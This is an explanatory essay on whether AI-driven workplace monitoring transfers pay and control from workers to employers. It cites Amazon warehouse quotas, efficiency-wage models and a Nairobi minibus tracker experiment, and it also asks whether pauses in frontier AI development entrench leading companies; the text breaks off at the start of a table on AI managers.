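# Can AI give managers control over workers, and do pauses in AI development protect incumbents?

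## The two questions and what would count as an answer

People who write about AI and power often make two claims together. The first is that AI lets a small group of managers or institutions direct workers closely and keep more of what those workers produce. The second is that pausing the most advanced AI development, which is often proposed to make the technology safer, would protect the companies already ahead by keeping new ones out. Either claim could be true without the other, and testing them requires different facts.

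### A packer and a start-up

Amazon gave a packer at its warehouse outside St. Louis, Missouri, a card that listed each step of her job and the seconds she had for it. She had to find a box, tape it, fetch the order, scan every item, close and label the box and put it on the line in 37 seconds, whether the order held one item or thirty. Majority staff of the US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) included her account in an investigation they published in December 2024. Workers elsewhere described an on-screen timer that resets with each scan. One of them had to average 13 seconds or less between scans over the whole shift, so a trip to the toilet or a jammed machine counted against him. Managers could look up how long each person had been idle. Amazon answered that it bases its expectations on what the team at a site achieves in a given week, and that failing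 to meet them is the exception.

For the other question, suppose a start-up is one year behind the leading AI laboratories when a pause begins. It has researchers, a contract for computing power and investors who expect it to catch up. Reflection AI of New York is a real company of this kind. Forlini reported in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (2026) that the company had billion-dollar computing agreements by the time it presented Beam. Marshall reported in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (2026) that Beam still scored below the best Chinese models on a test of command-line work.

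A pause that stops only the leading companies gives the start-up time to catch up. But if nobody may train anything more powerful than what they already have, the start-up stays a year behind for as long as the rule lasts, while the leaders keep selling the better product. Allyn reported in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that critics of a slowdown fear an outcome like the second, with power concentrating in the leading laboratories just as many others try to catch up.

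### Software, managers and owners

The packer worked under algorithmic management, in which software does some of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, setting the pace, or rating, paying or disciplining workers. Eurofound's *Platform work* (2025), a dossier from the EU agency for living and working conditions, reviews the classic functions of management and finds that software can already plan routes, match people to tasks, screen applicants, issue step-by-step instructions and track results, while people still set long-range strategy. Monitoring is a narrower term for recording what workers do, by any technology, so that an employer can judge or direct it.

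Neither one needs AI. Eurofound separates systems that follow fixed rules ("if X happens, do Y") from systems that learn patterns from data, and a timer that counts seconds between scans follows a very simple rule. *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions* (Rosenblum, 2026) describes one of Amazon's more ambitious tools, a model called Atlas that uses hundreds of data points to predict where workers will try to organise. But much of the evidence on software and control concerns scanners and timers. It applies to AI by extension, because it shows what employers do once they can measure work easily.

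Managers also need to be distinguished from owners. Owners, who in a large company are mostly shareholders, receive the profit that remains after wages and other costs. A manager is an employee with a salary and perhaps a bonus, and may care more about promotion, a bigger team or a quiet life than about maximizing profit. Employers can use software to monitor managers too. One low-level Amazon manager showed the Senate staff an auditing system that she had to use when reviewing her workers, which even included checking that the game on each workstation screen was running. A manager in that position has close control over packers but little over her own day, and the owners might make more profit by replacing her with more software.

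### Four claims about work

The first question contains four claims, and someone can believe the early ones and doubt the later ones.

1. AI makes close control possible. The technology has to observe the work, judge it well enough to act on, and get an instruction back in time, and workers must not be able to fool it easily. Demonstrations and experiments go a long way here.
2. Employers use it for close control. The same stream of data can bring a worker a warning or some help. Amazon says that algorithms in its warehouses direct people to pick and stow goods between the shoulder and mid-thigh, which reduces the strain on their backs. Only evidence from real workplaces reveals the usual mix.
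3. The gains go to managers and owners. If output per worker rises by a tenth, the extra money can end up as profit, managers' pay, wages or lower prices. Economists use the word rent for pay or profit above the least that would keep the worker or firm in place. A packer who would stay for $18 an hour and earns $21 gets $3 of rent, and closer control may help her employer take it. Much depends on her outside option, meaning what she would get by leaving. An employer that can hold pay down because workers have few other places to go has monopsony power.
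4. The effect scales from firms to whole societies. Here the usual yardstick is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers and not to owners of capital. One firm can squeeze its packers while other firms bid for them and the national figure hardly moves. The labour share could also fall with no monitoring anywhere, if machines simply replaced people.

### Who builds frontier models

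A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Training one means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic on specialised chips. More computing power has generally produced more capable models, so a company must secure chips, electricity and money before it has anything to sell, and it needs more of all three to serve its customers.

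A compute threshold is an amount of computation, or spending on it, above which a rule applies to a model or developer. Thresholds are appealing because regulators can count chips more easily than they can measure intelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post about a 2023 debate, describes an early version, a ban on models trained with more computation than OpenAI's GPT-4. They become outdated as better training methods get more capability out of the same computation and cheaper chips let more companies reach the threshold.

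Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes these from open-source models, which also come with the training data and code. A newcomer can run and adapt an open-weight model without being able to rebuild it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. A pause could stop the next release but could not recall the copies people already have.

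The best open-weight models are close behind the closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The imaginary start-up is a year behind, so its own model is worse than one it could download for free. Its future may therefore depend less on whether it is allowed to train models than on whether others are allowed to keep publishing theirs.

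### Three claims about a pause

A pause is a rule or agreement that temporarily stops or slows the development of frontier models. In 2026 people also talk of pacing, which means deliberately setting the speed of frontier development, with or without a full stop. The people in the 2023 debate already disagreed about what "pause" meant, though they all thought AI was dangerous.

The claim that a pause protects incumbents starts from the premise that it slows entrants more. Incumbents here are companies already at or near the frontier when the rule takes effect, and entrants are companies trying to reach it from behind or from outside the industry. Checking the premise requires the text of the rule and the costs of complying with it. The premise would be easy to believe if the rule grandfathered companies already in the market, exempting them while binding newcomers, and hard to believe if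 the rule bound only the largest developers.

ASeparate claim about motive is that incumbents seek pauses because of this advantage. A pause's effect doesn't reveal the motive for seeking it, since a company may ask for one out of real fear and still profit, or ask for one to gain an advantage and lose by it. Public behaviour often doesn't reveal the motive either. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies petitioned in 2026 for an international means of slowing development, saying that competition kept any one laboratory from slowing alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A company would want its rivals bound whether it was frightened or cynical. Regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated industry or its leading firms at the public's expense, can also develop years after a rule is made, whatever its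 makers intended.

The last claim, that the outcome is more concentrated than it would be without a pause, matters most for policy and is the easiest to get wrong. Entrenchment involves the same comparison, because it means that an incumbent's lead lasts longer, or earns more, than it would have without the rule. Suppose six companies build frontier models when a two-year pause begins and four do when it ends. That drop alone doesn't show that the pause reduced competition. If continued racing would have bankrupted all but two, the pause preserved competition. If racing would have produced nine, the pause did more damage than the fall from six to four suggests.

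So a pause should be compared with a world in which the companies keep racing, rather than with today's market. Racing might itself concentrate the industry, because each generation of models costs more. It might also lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better successors with little human work, so an early lead could keep growing. Quintin Pope argued in the 2023 debate that AI centralises power by default, and favoured rules that help small laboratories catch up. But open-weight developers might keep pace and spread the technology widely. The answer also depends on how concentration is measured, because the number of developers, their shares of revenue and their shares of the world's computing power may not change together.

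### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can identify the fact a dispute depends on, but establishing that fact takes evidence. In the start-up's case, the fact is whether the rule binds companies behind the frontier. Similarly, a model of a labour market can show what follows if workers can leave easily or if they can't, but someone has to observe which is true.

Experiments are best at establishing cause and effect. A researcher who monitors a random half of a group can attribute differences between the halves to the monitoring. But experiments are usually short and low-stakes, and participants who quit don't lose their livelihood. Employers run trials with higher stakes, but they choose what to test and which results to disclose. Amazon piloted forced breaks to see whether they slowed the work and affected muscle and joint disorders. It says the breaks were ineffective, but its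 public reply gives no figures. Experiments offer little evidence on the second question because nobody is going to randomly assign pauses to AI companies.

Workplace records involve real stakes, but what they show depends on the comparison chosen. In 2023 Amazon's warehouses recorded 6.54 injuries per 100 workers. The average was 4.8 for all US warehouses and 5.4 for those with 1,000 or more workers. Amazon prefers the second benchmark because the buildings it includes in that comparison average 1,400 employees. The Senate staff objected that Amazon employs nearly 80 percent of the people who work in warehouses of that size, so the company is largely comparing itself with itself. That is a good objection, but neither benchmark separates the effect of software from the effects of layout, robots or the holiday rush. Self-selection can also distort comparisons. The auditing system that the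 Amazon manager used listed a 20 percent rise in productivity for workers who play the on-screen games over those who do not. Amazon says the games are optional, so the workers who choose to play may be the ones who like to go fast.

Surveys can show how common a practice is across many employers, which a famous case cannot, but people can only report what they know. A worker may get instructions from a scanner without knowing whether a person or a program chose them, and Eurofound points out that even simple fixed rules can be opaque to the people under them. Interviews give more detail but are weaker evidence of how common a practice is. By Amazon's count, the Senate staff spoke to 135 of the company's more than 800,000 US employees, which is enough to establish that the timers exist but too few to show what a typical shift is like.

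Internal documents are the most direct evidence of a company's intentions. An Amazon team studied two temporary pandemic policies, extra time off and a halt to discipline for missing speed requirements, and concluded that both lowered the risk of injury. Company leaders declined to make them permanent, citing productivity, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. Amazon says that its economists found the study flawed and that the company never used it. The documents are strong evidence of what the team recommended but much weaker evidence that it was right, because so much else changed in 2020. A document about a tool also doesn't prove that the tool works. The Atlas papers came out of a dispute with the Canadian union Unifor, which had still won certification at a warehouse near Vancouver, after the labour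 board found that Amazon had interfered in the union drive.

Official rulings need similar caution. France's data protection authority, CNIL, fined Amazon €32 million in December 2023 and ruled three of its scanner indicators illegal, including one that flags ten minutes of inactivity (*Employee monitoring*, 2024). According to PPC Land, France's highest administrative court found all three lawful two years later and cut the fine to €15 million, though it agreed that keeping every indicator for 31 days was excessive. The regulator and the court disagreed about how much monitoring is excessive, but both accepted that Amazon tracked inactivity through the scanners.

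Other industries have already gone through freezes and licensing rules, so we can study how those turned out, which we cannot yet do for AI. But there are few such cases, and people tend to interpret them to fit the views they already hold. In the 2023 debate, Gerald Monroe took the spread of nuclear weapons as proof that a pause cannot hold, while David Manheim pointed to the arms treaties that worked and to how many more countries might have had nuclear weapons without them.

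Market data are current and plentiful, but estimates of how far open-weight models trail depend heavily on how the lag is measured. Raschka estimates 93 days. The research group Epoch AI puts the average at four months since January 2026, and its *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on cyber skills. *How far behind are open models?* found gaps of roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. All of these figures leave out whatever the laboratories have built but not released. A lead in capability is also not the same as market power. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that cheap open models will turn AI into a commodity, which would ruin the leaders' margins even if they stayed ahead. Evidence of entrenchment would therefore have to include prices, profits and how easily customers switch,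 as well as test scores.

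## Theories of how AI could shift power and pay from workers to managers

Economists have several explanations for rent like the packer's $3 an hour, and each suggests a way AI might let her employer keep it. Her employer may pay it so that she works hard when nobody is watching, in which case better monitoring would make it unnecessary. She may get it because she knows things about the job that nobody else does, but software could extract that knowledge from recordings of her work. Or her employer may not know that she would settle for less, and AI could help it find out.

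### Paying people enough to fear losing the job

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, explained why an employer that can't see how hard people work might pay more than it needs to attract them. The harshest penalty it can impose for shirking is dismissal, which doesn't deter workers who can immediately find an identical job. So the employer raises pay to make the job worth keeping. Other employers do the same, so its jobs no longer pay more than theirs, but they all hire fewer people at the higher wage. Dismissed workers then risk unemployment, which gives them a reason not to shirk.

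The lowest wage that prevents shirking takes only a few lines to derive. Acemoglu (2024), in *Efficiency Wages*, an MIT lecture, gives it in roughly this notation:

- w is the wage, and e is what effort costs the worker, in money.
- q is the rate at which the employer detects shirking. If q is 2 a year, a shirker lasts about six months on average.
- b is the rate at which jobs end for other reasons, such as a closure or a move.
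- r is the worker's discount rate, meaning how much less she values money next year than money now.
- V is the value of being unemployed, counting benefits and the prospect of another job. Multiplying it by r turns that lump sum into a yearly income.
- J is the value of having the job and doing it properly.

The yearly return on any asset is the income it brings plus the expected gain or loss in its value. For a job, that means

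rJ = w − e + b(V − J), which rearranges to (r + b)(J − V) = w − e − rV.

Shirking saves the worker e a year, but it exposes her at rate q to losing the difference between J and V. She works only if q(J − V) is at least e, so the job has to be worth at least e/q more to her than unemployment. Putting e/q in place of J − V gives the no-shirking wage:

w = rV + e + (r + b)e/q

In the worker's wage, rV equals what she could get by leaving, and e is compensation for her effort. The remainder, (r + b)e/q, is rent, which shrinks as detection improves.

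Suppose effort (e) costs a worker $10,000 a year and r + b is 0.2. When q is 0.5, a shirker expects to go two years before being caught, and the premium is 0.2 × $10,000 / 0.5, or $4,000. If software raises q to 2, the premium falls to $1,000. With rV at $20,000, the wage drops from $34,000 to $31,000.

If every employer installs the same software, rather than just one firm, V falls as well, because the next job also pays less. Suppose r and b are each 0.1, unemployment is 10 percent, and benefits and free time are worth 2 a year to someone out of work. The starting wage is again 34, and raising q to 2 everywhere would cut it to 17.5 if unemployment didn't change. But unemployment would fall, because firms hire more people when labour is cheaper. Workers would then fear dismissal less, and wages would recover part of the loss. Shapiro and Stiglitz's model ends up with lower wages and less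 unemployment, so better monitoring hurts people who have jobs and helps some who don't. The unemployed in the model would work for less than the going wage, but no employer believes they would work hard for it.

The model leaves out the possibility that diligent workers are fired by mistake. Suppose the new software leads the employer to fire shirkers at a rate of 2 a year and diligent workers at a rate of 0.5. Effort then protects a worker less, and her job is less likely to last whatever she does. The employer has to pay a premium of (0.2 + 0.5) × 10 / (2 − 0.5), or about 4.7, which is more than it paid before installing the software. So the prediction that pay will fall depends on the software catching shirkers without getting too many diligent workers fired, or at least on workers believing that it does.

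Some evidence suggests that pay and supervision substitute for each other. Acemoglu cites a 1991 study by Krueger, which found that company-owned fast-food restaurants paid more than franchised ones and gave larger pay rises for staying. Supervision is presumably looser at company-owned restaurants because franchisees have their own money at stake. Cappelli and Chauvin studied a carmaker that paid the same wage at all its plants, and found that it dismissed fewer people for disciplinary reasons where that wage was further above local pay. Acemoglu is more doubtful about the older argument from pay gaps between industries, because those gaps could also come from unpleasant work or from differences in ability that researchers can't observe.

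### Monitoring as a way of moving money

Shapiro and Stiglitz's basic model takes q, the chance of catching a shirking worker, as given. *The labor market and corporate structure* (Acemoglu and Newman, 2002) lets firms raise q by hiring supervisors. If another $1 of supervision per worker lets a firm cut each wage by $2, the firm gains $1 per worker. But the $2 only moves from workers to owners, while the $1 pays for a supervisor who could have been producing something. Acemoglu and Newman therefore call monitoring a type of "rent-seeking", and they prove that an unregulated market in their model never maximises output net of costs.

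Taxing profits to raise wages would increase net output in the model, because better-paid workers need less monitoring. But owners would lose, so the market is still efficient in the weaker sense economists often use, that nobody can gain without someone else losing. Shapiro and Stiglitz also found too much monitoring in one special case of their model, and showed that taxing monitoring would help.

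In Acemoglu and Newman's model, a minimum wage or a strong union reduces monitoring, because a firm that has to pay well anyway can rely on workers wanting to keep their jobs. A shortage of workers discourages monitoring by raising pay and making supervisors expensive, but it also makes workers less afraid of dismissal, which gives firms more reason to monitor them. The net result is less monitoring in most versions of the model and no change in the version closest to Shapiro and Stiglitz's. Acemoglu and Newman thought this might explain why the United States and Canada had more managers per worker than Italy, Spain, Japan or Norway between 1973 and 1995, though countries don't all count managers the same way.

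AI makes monitoring cheaper, so firms in this model would buy more of it and pay workers less. But the lower price also weakens the objection that monitoring wastes resources. If a monitoring program costs almost nothing to run, it uses very few resources, even while it moves more money from workers to owners than a supervisor did. The remaining objections are mostly about who should have the money, along with any stress or injuries that monitoring causes workers, which the model doesn't count.

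Skott and Guy (2007) described information technology as "power-biased" because it had let firms watch low-skilled workers more closely, which weakened those workers' position. In their model, effort can vary, and low-skilled workers may end up working harder for relatively less pay, with more of them unemployed. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, by contrast, closer monitoring creates jobs.

In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu (2021) argued that companies and governments were developing AI in ways that strengthened their position against workers and citizens. He didn't think the technology had to work that way, and he acknowledged that there was no conclusive evidence the harms were imminent or substantial. He also doubted that more competition would be enough to prevent them.

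### Copying what workers know

Even a closely monitored worker can bargain if nobody else knows how to do her job. Stephen Marglin, a Harvard economist, argued in *What Do Bosses Do?* (1974) that employers had long organised work with this in mind. Dividing a craft into small steps is usually explained as a way to produce more through specialisation. Marglin thought it also made the boss indispensable, because workers who each knew only one step needed someone to combine the steps and sell the product. An employer might therefore prefer one of two equally productive ways of working because it gave him more control.

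An employer buys a worker's time and then has to get work out of it. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) traces this argument from Karl Marx onwards. Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) extended it to modern factories and offices, arguing that managers got work out of people by taking over the planning and leaving workers to carry it out. The classic example is Frederick Taylor's time-and-motion studies, in which managers broke a job into measured steps, prescribed the best way to do each one, and could then hire lower-paid people who needed less training.

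Later writers in the same tradition thought Braverman had portrayed workers as too passive. Andrew Friedman pointed out that managers often give workers some discretion because they need the workers' initiative. Michael Burawoy described machinists who treated beating their production quotas as a game, so they pushed themselves without much coercion.

Friedrich Hayek's work suggests a limit to how much central planners can take over. He argued in 1945 that nobody could plan a whole economy, because much of the knowledge it depends on is local, changes quickly and is hard to put into words. A shopkeeper, for example, knows what is left in the storeroom and which customer is about to go elsewhere. Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to the person on the spot.

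Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, examine how this argument changes once software can capture such knowledge. In their model, the manager of a local café chooses how much effort to put into learning the neighbourhood's tastes. If she owns the shop and its ovens, she can profit from what she learns even if she falls out with the franchise company, so she learns more. As long as only she has this knowledge, the better arrangement in the model is for her to own the café, because headquarters can't do anything useful with the ovens without her.

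If headquarters can extract the knowledge from sales records, it can own both the ovens and the knowledge. The question is then whether coordinating the cafés is worth more than the manager's lost motivation. With two cafés, central ownership is certain to produce more when

λ > 1 + 3α

λ is how many times more valuable her extra effort becomes when headquarters directs the cafés together. α is the value she could get from that effort working alone, as a share of what she could get working alongside headquarters. If α is 0.2, central ownership wins when coordination makes her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. It can also win below that threshold if headquarters' own effort matters enough.

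The threshold also depends on how many cafés headquarters has time to think about. With 100 identical cafés and the same α, the threshold is about 2.4 if headquarters can keep track of only 50 and about 1.2 if it can keep track of all 100. AI that reads more and reasons faster therefore lowers the threshold, even if it collects no new information about any café.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's best example is from the 1980s, when Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system that gave each shop instructions on when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," said co-founder Debbi Fields. The system separated planning from doing, as Braverman described, but it took the planning away from managers rather than from workers.

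AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to local operators. Goldfarb's *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, notes that much of a franchise's valuable know-how is held at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the local routine is already in a manual. A restaurant owner whose AI can forecast demand and manage stock might not need the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but think centralized control will still prevail where coordination matters a great deal. They also expect people on site to keep making some decisions for a while, especially in rare situations with little data.

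Bloom, Garicano, Sadun and Van Reenen (2014) had earlier found signs of both effects in American and European manufacturing. Tools that helped people find and use information were associated with more autonomy for plant managers and workers, while tools that made communication easier were associated with less, since people could more easily pass problems upwards. AI does both. An assistant that helps a technician diagnose a fault would tend to decentralise decisions, while a live report to head office on the technician's work would tend to centralise them. Companies have some choice over which kind they buy.

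AI can shift pay from workers to a firm even if it doesn't shift any decisions from workers to managers. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) models a firm that records its workers in one period and uses the recordings to train an AI that could do their work in the next. Suppose a worker produces $40 an hour and has enough bargaining power to get half, so she earns $20. If the AI could produce $24 an hour without her, she adds only $16, and her pay falls to half of that, or $8. She still produces $40, but the firm now keeps $32 instead of $20. Her pay falls even if the AI never does any work, because the firm could use it in her place.

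A worker who sees this coming has a reason to hide what she knows. In the model, if hiding knowledge has no downside for workers, they contribute none, the AI never becomes good, and both sides end up poorer than they would have been without it. Cullen and colleagues tested whether workers would become less willing to share what they know in an online experiment with 1,039 employed Americans. Among people who had useful work information in private messages or AI prompts, those who had watched a video about training AI on workplace surveillance were about 6 percent less willing to share it. The difference is small and based on what people said they would do.

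About 70 percent of the people who saw that video liked the idea of owning and selling their own work data. In the model, selling data individually can backfire badly. If the AI can learn roughly the same things from everyone's recordings, each worker's recordings are worth little once the others have sold theirs, and the AI still weakens that worker's position. Workers do better when they bargain as a group and can withhold all the data at once, although the model ignores disagreements within the group.

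At least some know-how seems to be copyable. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,179 customer support agents as they gained access to an AI assistant. Novices and low-skilled agents resolved 34 percent more issues per hour, while the most experienced agents hardly changed. The study also found suggestive evidence that the assistant was spreading the best agents' methods. This made novices more valuable and experts less scarce. How that affects their pay depends on who else would hire them.

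### Finding out what each worker would accept

Naidu and Posner (2020), in *Labor Monopsony and the Limits of the Law*, argue that much of employers' power over pay, known as monopsony power, comes from ordinary friction and exists even where there are many employers. Looking for a job takes time, and another job may be too far away or have the wrong hours. Breaking up large employers would not remove this kind of power.

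An employer with this power makes less if it must pay everyone the same wage. For example, three packers might each bring in $25 an hour and be willing to stay for $18, $20 and $22. At a wage of $22, all three stay and the employer makes $9 an hour. At $20, it loses one of them but makes $10, so it picks $20. If software can estimate each packer's minimum, the employer can pay them $18, $20 and $22, keep all three and make $15. The packer who would accept $18 loses the $2 an hour she was getting above her minimum, but the one who needs $22 keeps her job, and the warehouse ships more.

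Setting pay individually can raise output and still leave workers with nothing above the minimum they would accept. In the no-shirking formula, the employer has learned each worker's rV and e, so it no longer has to pay everyone enough to keep the most reluctant worker it wants. It could learn these values by offering slightly different rates for different shifts and seeing who accepts them. Pay records from platforms can show whether companies do this.

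Competition between employers limits this. A rival that offers everyone $24 raises all three minimums to about $24, whatever the software has learned. Workers may also turn down low offers to seem hard to please, though that works best for people with savings. Employers, too, may be wary of causing resentment. Acemoglu's lecture cites surveys in which firms were often unwilling to cut wages because they expected people to put in less effort.

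### Six ways for software to exert control

Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) reviewed the research on algorithms at work and found six techniques that employers use to control workers. According to *Algorithmic Management*, an essay on the field, these techniques serve three purposes that a human boss also has: directing, evaluating and disciplining workers.

Software can direct workers by restricting what they see or can do, or by recommending a course of action. A ride-hailing app might hide a passenger's destination until the driver accepts, or suggest a busier part of town. Software can also be used to evaluate workers by recording what they do and rating it, often with scores from customers. Employers can use it to discipline workers by replacing those who fall short, or by rewarding those who do well with bonuses, better shifts or points in a game.

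Recording and rating raise q, the rate at which an employer catches shirkers. Quick replacement makes it easier for the employer to carry out a threat of dismissal. Restriction may be the least obvious of the six, because it also affects bargaining. A driver who can't see what a trip pays, or what other drivers get, has trouble knowing when to refuse. Recommendations are harder to classify, since a good one helps a novice but can also turn an expert's judgement into a step anyone can follow.

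*Algorithmic Management* describes Wood's distinction between systems that wait for a manager to step in, systems that run without one, and systems that no manager can override. Most are of the first kind, and ride-hailing is a rare example of greater automation. According to the essay, the same technique can also have different results in different workplaces. In one study of wearable devices in labour-intensive workplaces, standardised tasks came with staff cuts where workers had little bargaining power and with less intense work where they had a lot.

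### Good workers, bad bosses and the option to leave

Some workers have reason to want more measurement. An employer that can't tell fast packers from slow ones will tend to pay them alike, and a supervisor with only impressions to go on can promote a friend. A record of what each person did gives fast packers evidence of their speed and lets the supervisor's boss notice that the friend keeps getting the best shifts.

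*Motivation Under Monopsony* (Stratton, 2026) models workers who rarely receive outside offers and whose pay the employer can renegotiate. Unexpectedly good performance brings them small raises, while unexpectedly bad performance brings large pay cuts or job loss, so they aim to be acceptable rather than excellent and avoid risky projects. More precise measurement could make this worse, because a fast packer's record helps her much more if rival employers can see it and bid for her. If the record stays inside her employer's system, only her employer learns what she is worth.

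The option to leave matters in all of these theories. In the no-shirking formula, a $1 rise in the value of leaving (rV) raises the wage by $1, however good the monitoring is. AI could increase that value by making people more useful to other employers or by letting them work for themselves. Goldfarb points to the millions of small sellers who use Amazon's marketplace and Shopify for logistics, payments and analytics that once required a large company. AI could also reduce the value of leaving if every employer buys the same monitoring tools, or if employers across society need fewer workers because of machines.

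### Would managers be the winners?

James Burnham, an American philosopher who had recently broken with Marxism, predicted in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941) that managers would replace capitalists as the ruling class. He thought owners had become passive, while the people who directed production decided who could use the factories and who got the proceeds. He also expected states to take over industry and managers to rule through them. Private ownership survived, contrary to his prediction, but his argument that control matters more than legal title fits cases where a few people decide what software measures.

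The economic models mostly imply that owners would gain, rather than managers. When the packer's premium falls from 4 to 1, the other 3 becomes profit, and her supervisor gets a share only if he can bargain for one. In Acemoglu and Newman's fuller model, managers are also employees who would shirk if nobody checked on them, so owners have to pay them a premium to prevent it. AI that monitors managers reduces their premium just as it reduces the packer's. Managers in that model only monitor other people, so software that monitors workers directly could eliminate their jobs.

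Senior executives are in a stronger position than lower-level managers. An owner can use software to check on a shift supervisor, but it is far harder to tell whether a chief executive made a good decision, and the results may take years to arrive. Zhang and Zhong, two finance economists, suggest that employees also act as a check on executives, because they know a lot about the firm and can leave when its leaders do badly. That check is weaker where employees have nowhere else to go, or where the firm no longer needs many of them.

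## Experiments on monitored workers and AI managers

Economic theory predicts that an employer who sees more of the work will keep more of the money, but not how much more, or whether the gain will come from lower pay or harder work. An experiment on minibuses in Nairobi showed both for one kind of job, using a tracking device and a phone app, neither of which used AI. Experiments with AI managers are newer and mostly measure how people feel and how hard they try when a machine judges them.

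### Trackers on Nairobi's minibuses

The owner of a Nairobi minibus, or matatu, hires a driver one day at a time. She sets a daily target, about $31 on average, and he hands over fares up to that amount and keeps the rest. If he comes up short, she may hire someone else the next day. Because she also pays for repairs, such as a broken axle, he has a reason to dodge traffic jams by taking rough back roads where he has no licence to operate.

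Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2021), in *Monitoring in Target Contracts*, fitted trackers to 255 matatus whose owners had only one vehicle. For six months, a randomly chosen half of the owners had an app showing where the vehicle went, how long and how far it ran, and any safety violations. The other owners' trackers sent the same data only to the researchers. Drivers in both groups knew about the device, but the researchers didn't tell them whether the owner could see the data, so any difference between the groups had to come from what owners did with the data. The app couldn't count passengers, and owners with the app knew no more about the day's fares than owners without it.

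By the sixth month, drivers whose owners had the app were working 1.47 hours a day more than other drivers, an increase of about 10 percent in a job where 14-hour days were already normal. They also stayed closer to their licensed routes, and their daily repair costs were $2, or 46 percent, lower. Total fares hardly changed. Owners' profits were about 12 percent, or $4.40 a day, higher in the fourth and fifth months, enough to recover the $125 cost of the device in less than three months.

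Owners kept the same type of contract. The daily target may have fallen slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Drivers' pay rose by about 23 cents a day. Before the experiment, they took home about $9.60 for a full day, or roughly 65 cents an hour, so the extra time earned them much less per hour than the rest of the day.

Kelley and colleagues fitted a model of the contract to their data to work out whether monitoring left drivers better or worse off. They estimated that, without monitoring, the job was worth $442 more to a driver than his next best option, counting all the future days he could expect to keep it. This is the quantity J − V in the no-shirking model, and it equals about 46 days' pay. With monitoring it fell by $31, or 7 percent, because the driver's extra pay didn't fully make up for longer and more careful days. The owner gained about $41, so together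 they were $10 better off.

Those figures depend on the model, which fits some of the data poorly, so the direction of the result is easier to trust than the exact split. The model predicted that monitoring would raise drivers' pay by 93 cents a day, but the observed rise was 23 cents, so the model may understate what drivers lost. It also predicted a smaller increase in profits than owners reported.

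In Nairobi, the driver's rent shrank because he worked longer hours, even though his pay rose slightly, whereas Shapiro and Stiglitz would have expected it to shrink through a lower wage. Acemoglu and Newman's complaint that monitoring mainly redistributes money is partly right here, but having fewer broken axles saved the owner money at no one else's expense.

In a survey after the experiment, 65 percent of drivers said the tracker made their job easier and 26 percent said it changed nothing, according to a World Bank blog post. Many said that owners now trusted them more. These answers are hard to reconcile with a loss of $31, but the model has no term for trust, and a driver might prefer a calmer owner to an extra hour at home. Passengers gained nothing measurable, since the frequency of unsafe driving didn't change.

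*Monitoring in Small Firms* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2024), the later version of the study, reports the same pattern of more effort, less risk and higher profits. It describes the evidence that owners went on to buy more vehicles as suggestive, whereas the 2021 version reported an 11 percent increase in fleet size.

Drivers may fare worse in places where more owners have the app. Few owners in Nairobi had it, and roughly 15,000 minibuses circulate there, so a driver who disliked the new arrangement could look for an owner who couldn't watch him. The model holds the value of that option fixed. If every owner had the app, leaving would be worth less, and owners could ask more of their drivers.

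### Callers who could cheat

Researchers can also study monitoring by reducing it. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues did this in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), an experiment with 768 employees of an American telemarketing company. The employees phoned people to ask for donations to a nonprofit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*.

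When monitoring was reduced, some callers cheated much more, but many didn't take advantage of it. Under the no-shirking model, everyone is a potential shirker, so all of them should have cheated more. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues such experiments, the callers who did tended to think their employer was unfair or uncaring. The Lab puts the difference in response between the two groups at 78 percent, measured by the ratio of bad calls to good ones.

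If many people work properly when nobody is watching, their employer gains less from monitoring them than the formula implies. Monitoring might backfire by convincing more of them that the employer doesn't care about them. But the experiment can't establish that, because the researchers varied the monitoring and not the callers' opinion of the company. People who already cheat may also think badly of their employer to justify their cheating.

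### An AI manager that paid 40 percent less

In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) hired 382 players to work in a virtual factory in Minecraft, a video game in which players mine materials and make things from them. Each player had three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, a manager rated the player as beginner, intermediate or advanced, with a bonus of nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents respectively.

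The researchers randomly assigned each worker one of four kinds of manager: another player who had done well in training, a similar player who also got advice from an AI, or one of two AI programs. One program applied rules about how quickly a worker progressed towards the pickaxe, and the other had learned from ratings that online workers gave to videos of the game.

| Manager | Ratings of "advanced" | Average bonus per attempt | Estimated change in motivation, with 95% range |
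|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46% | 29 cents | (comparison group) |
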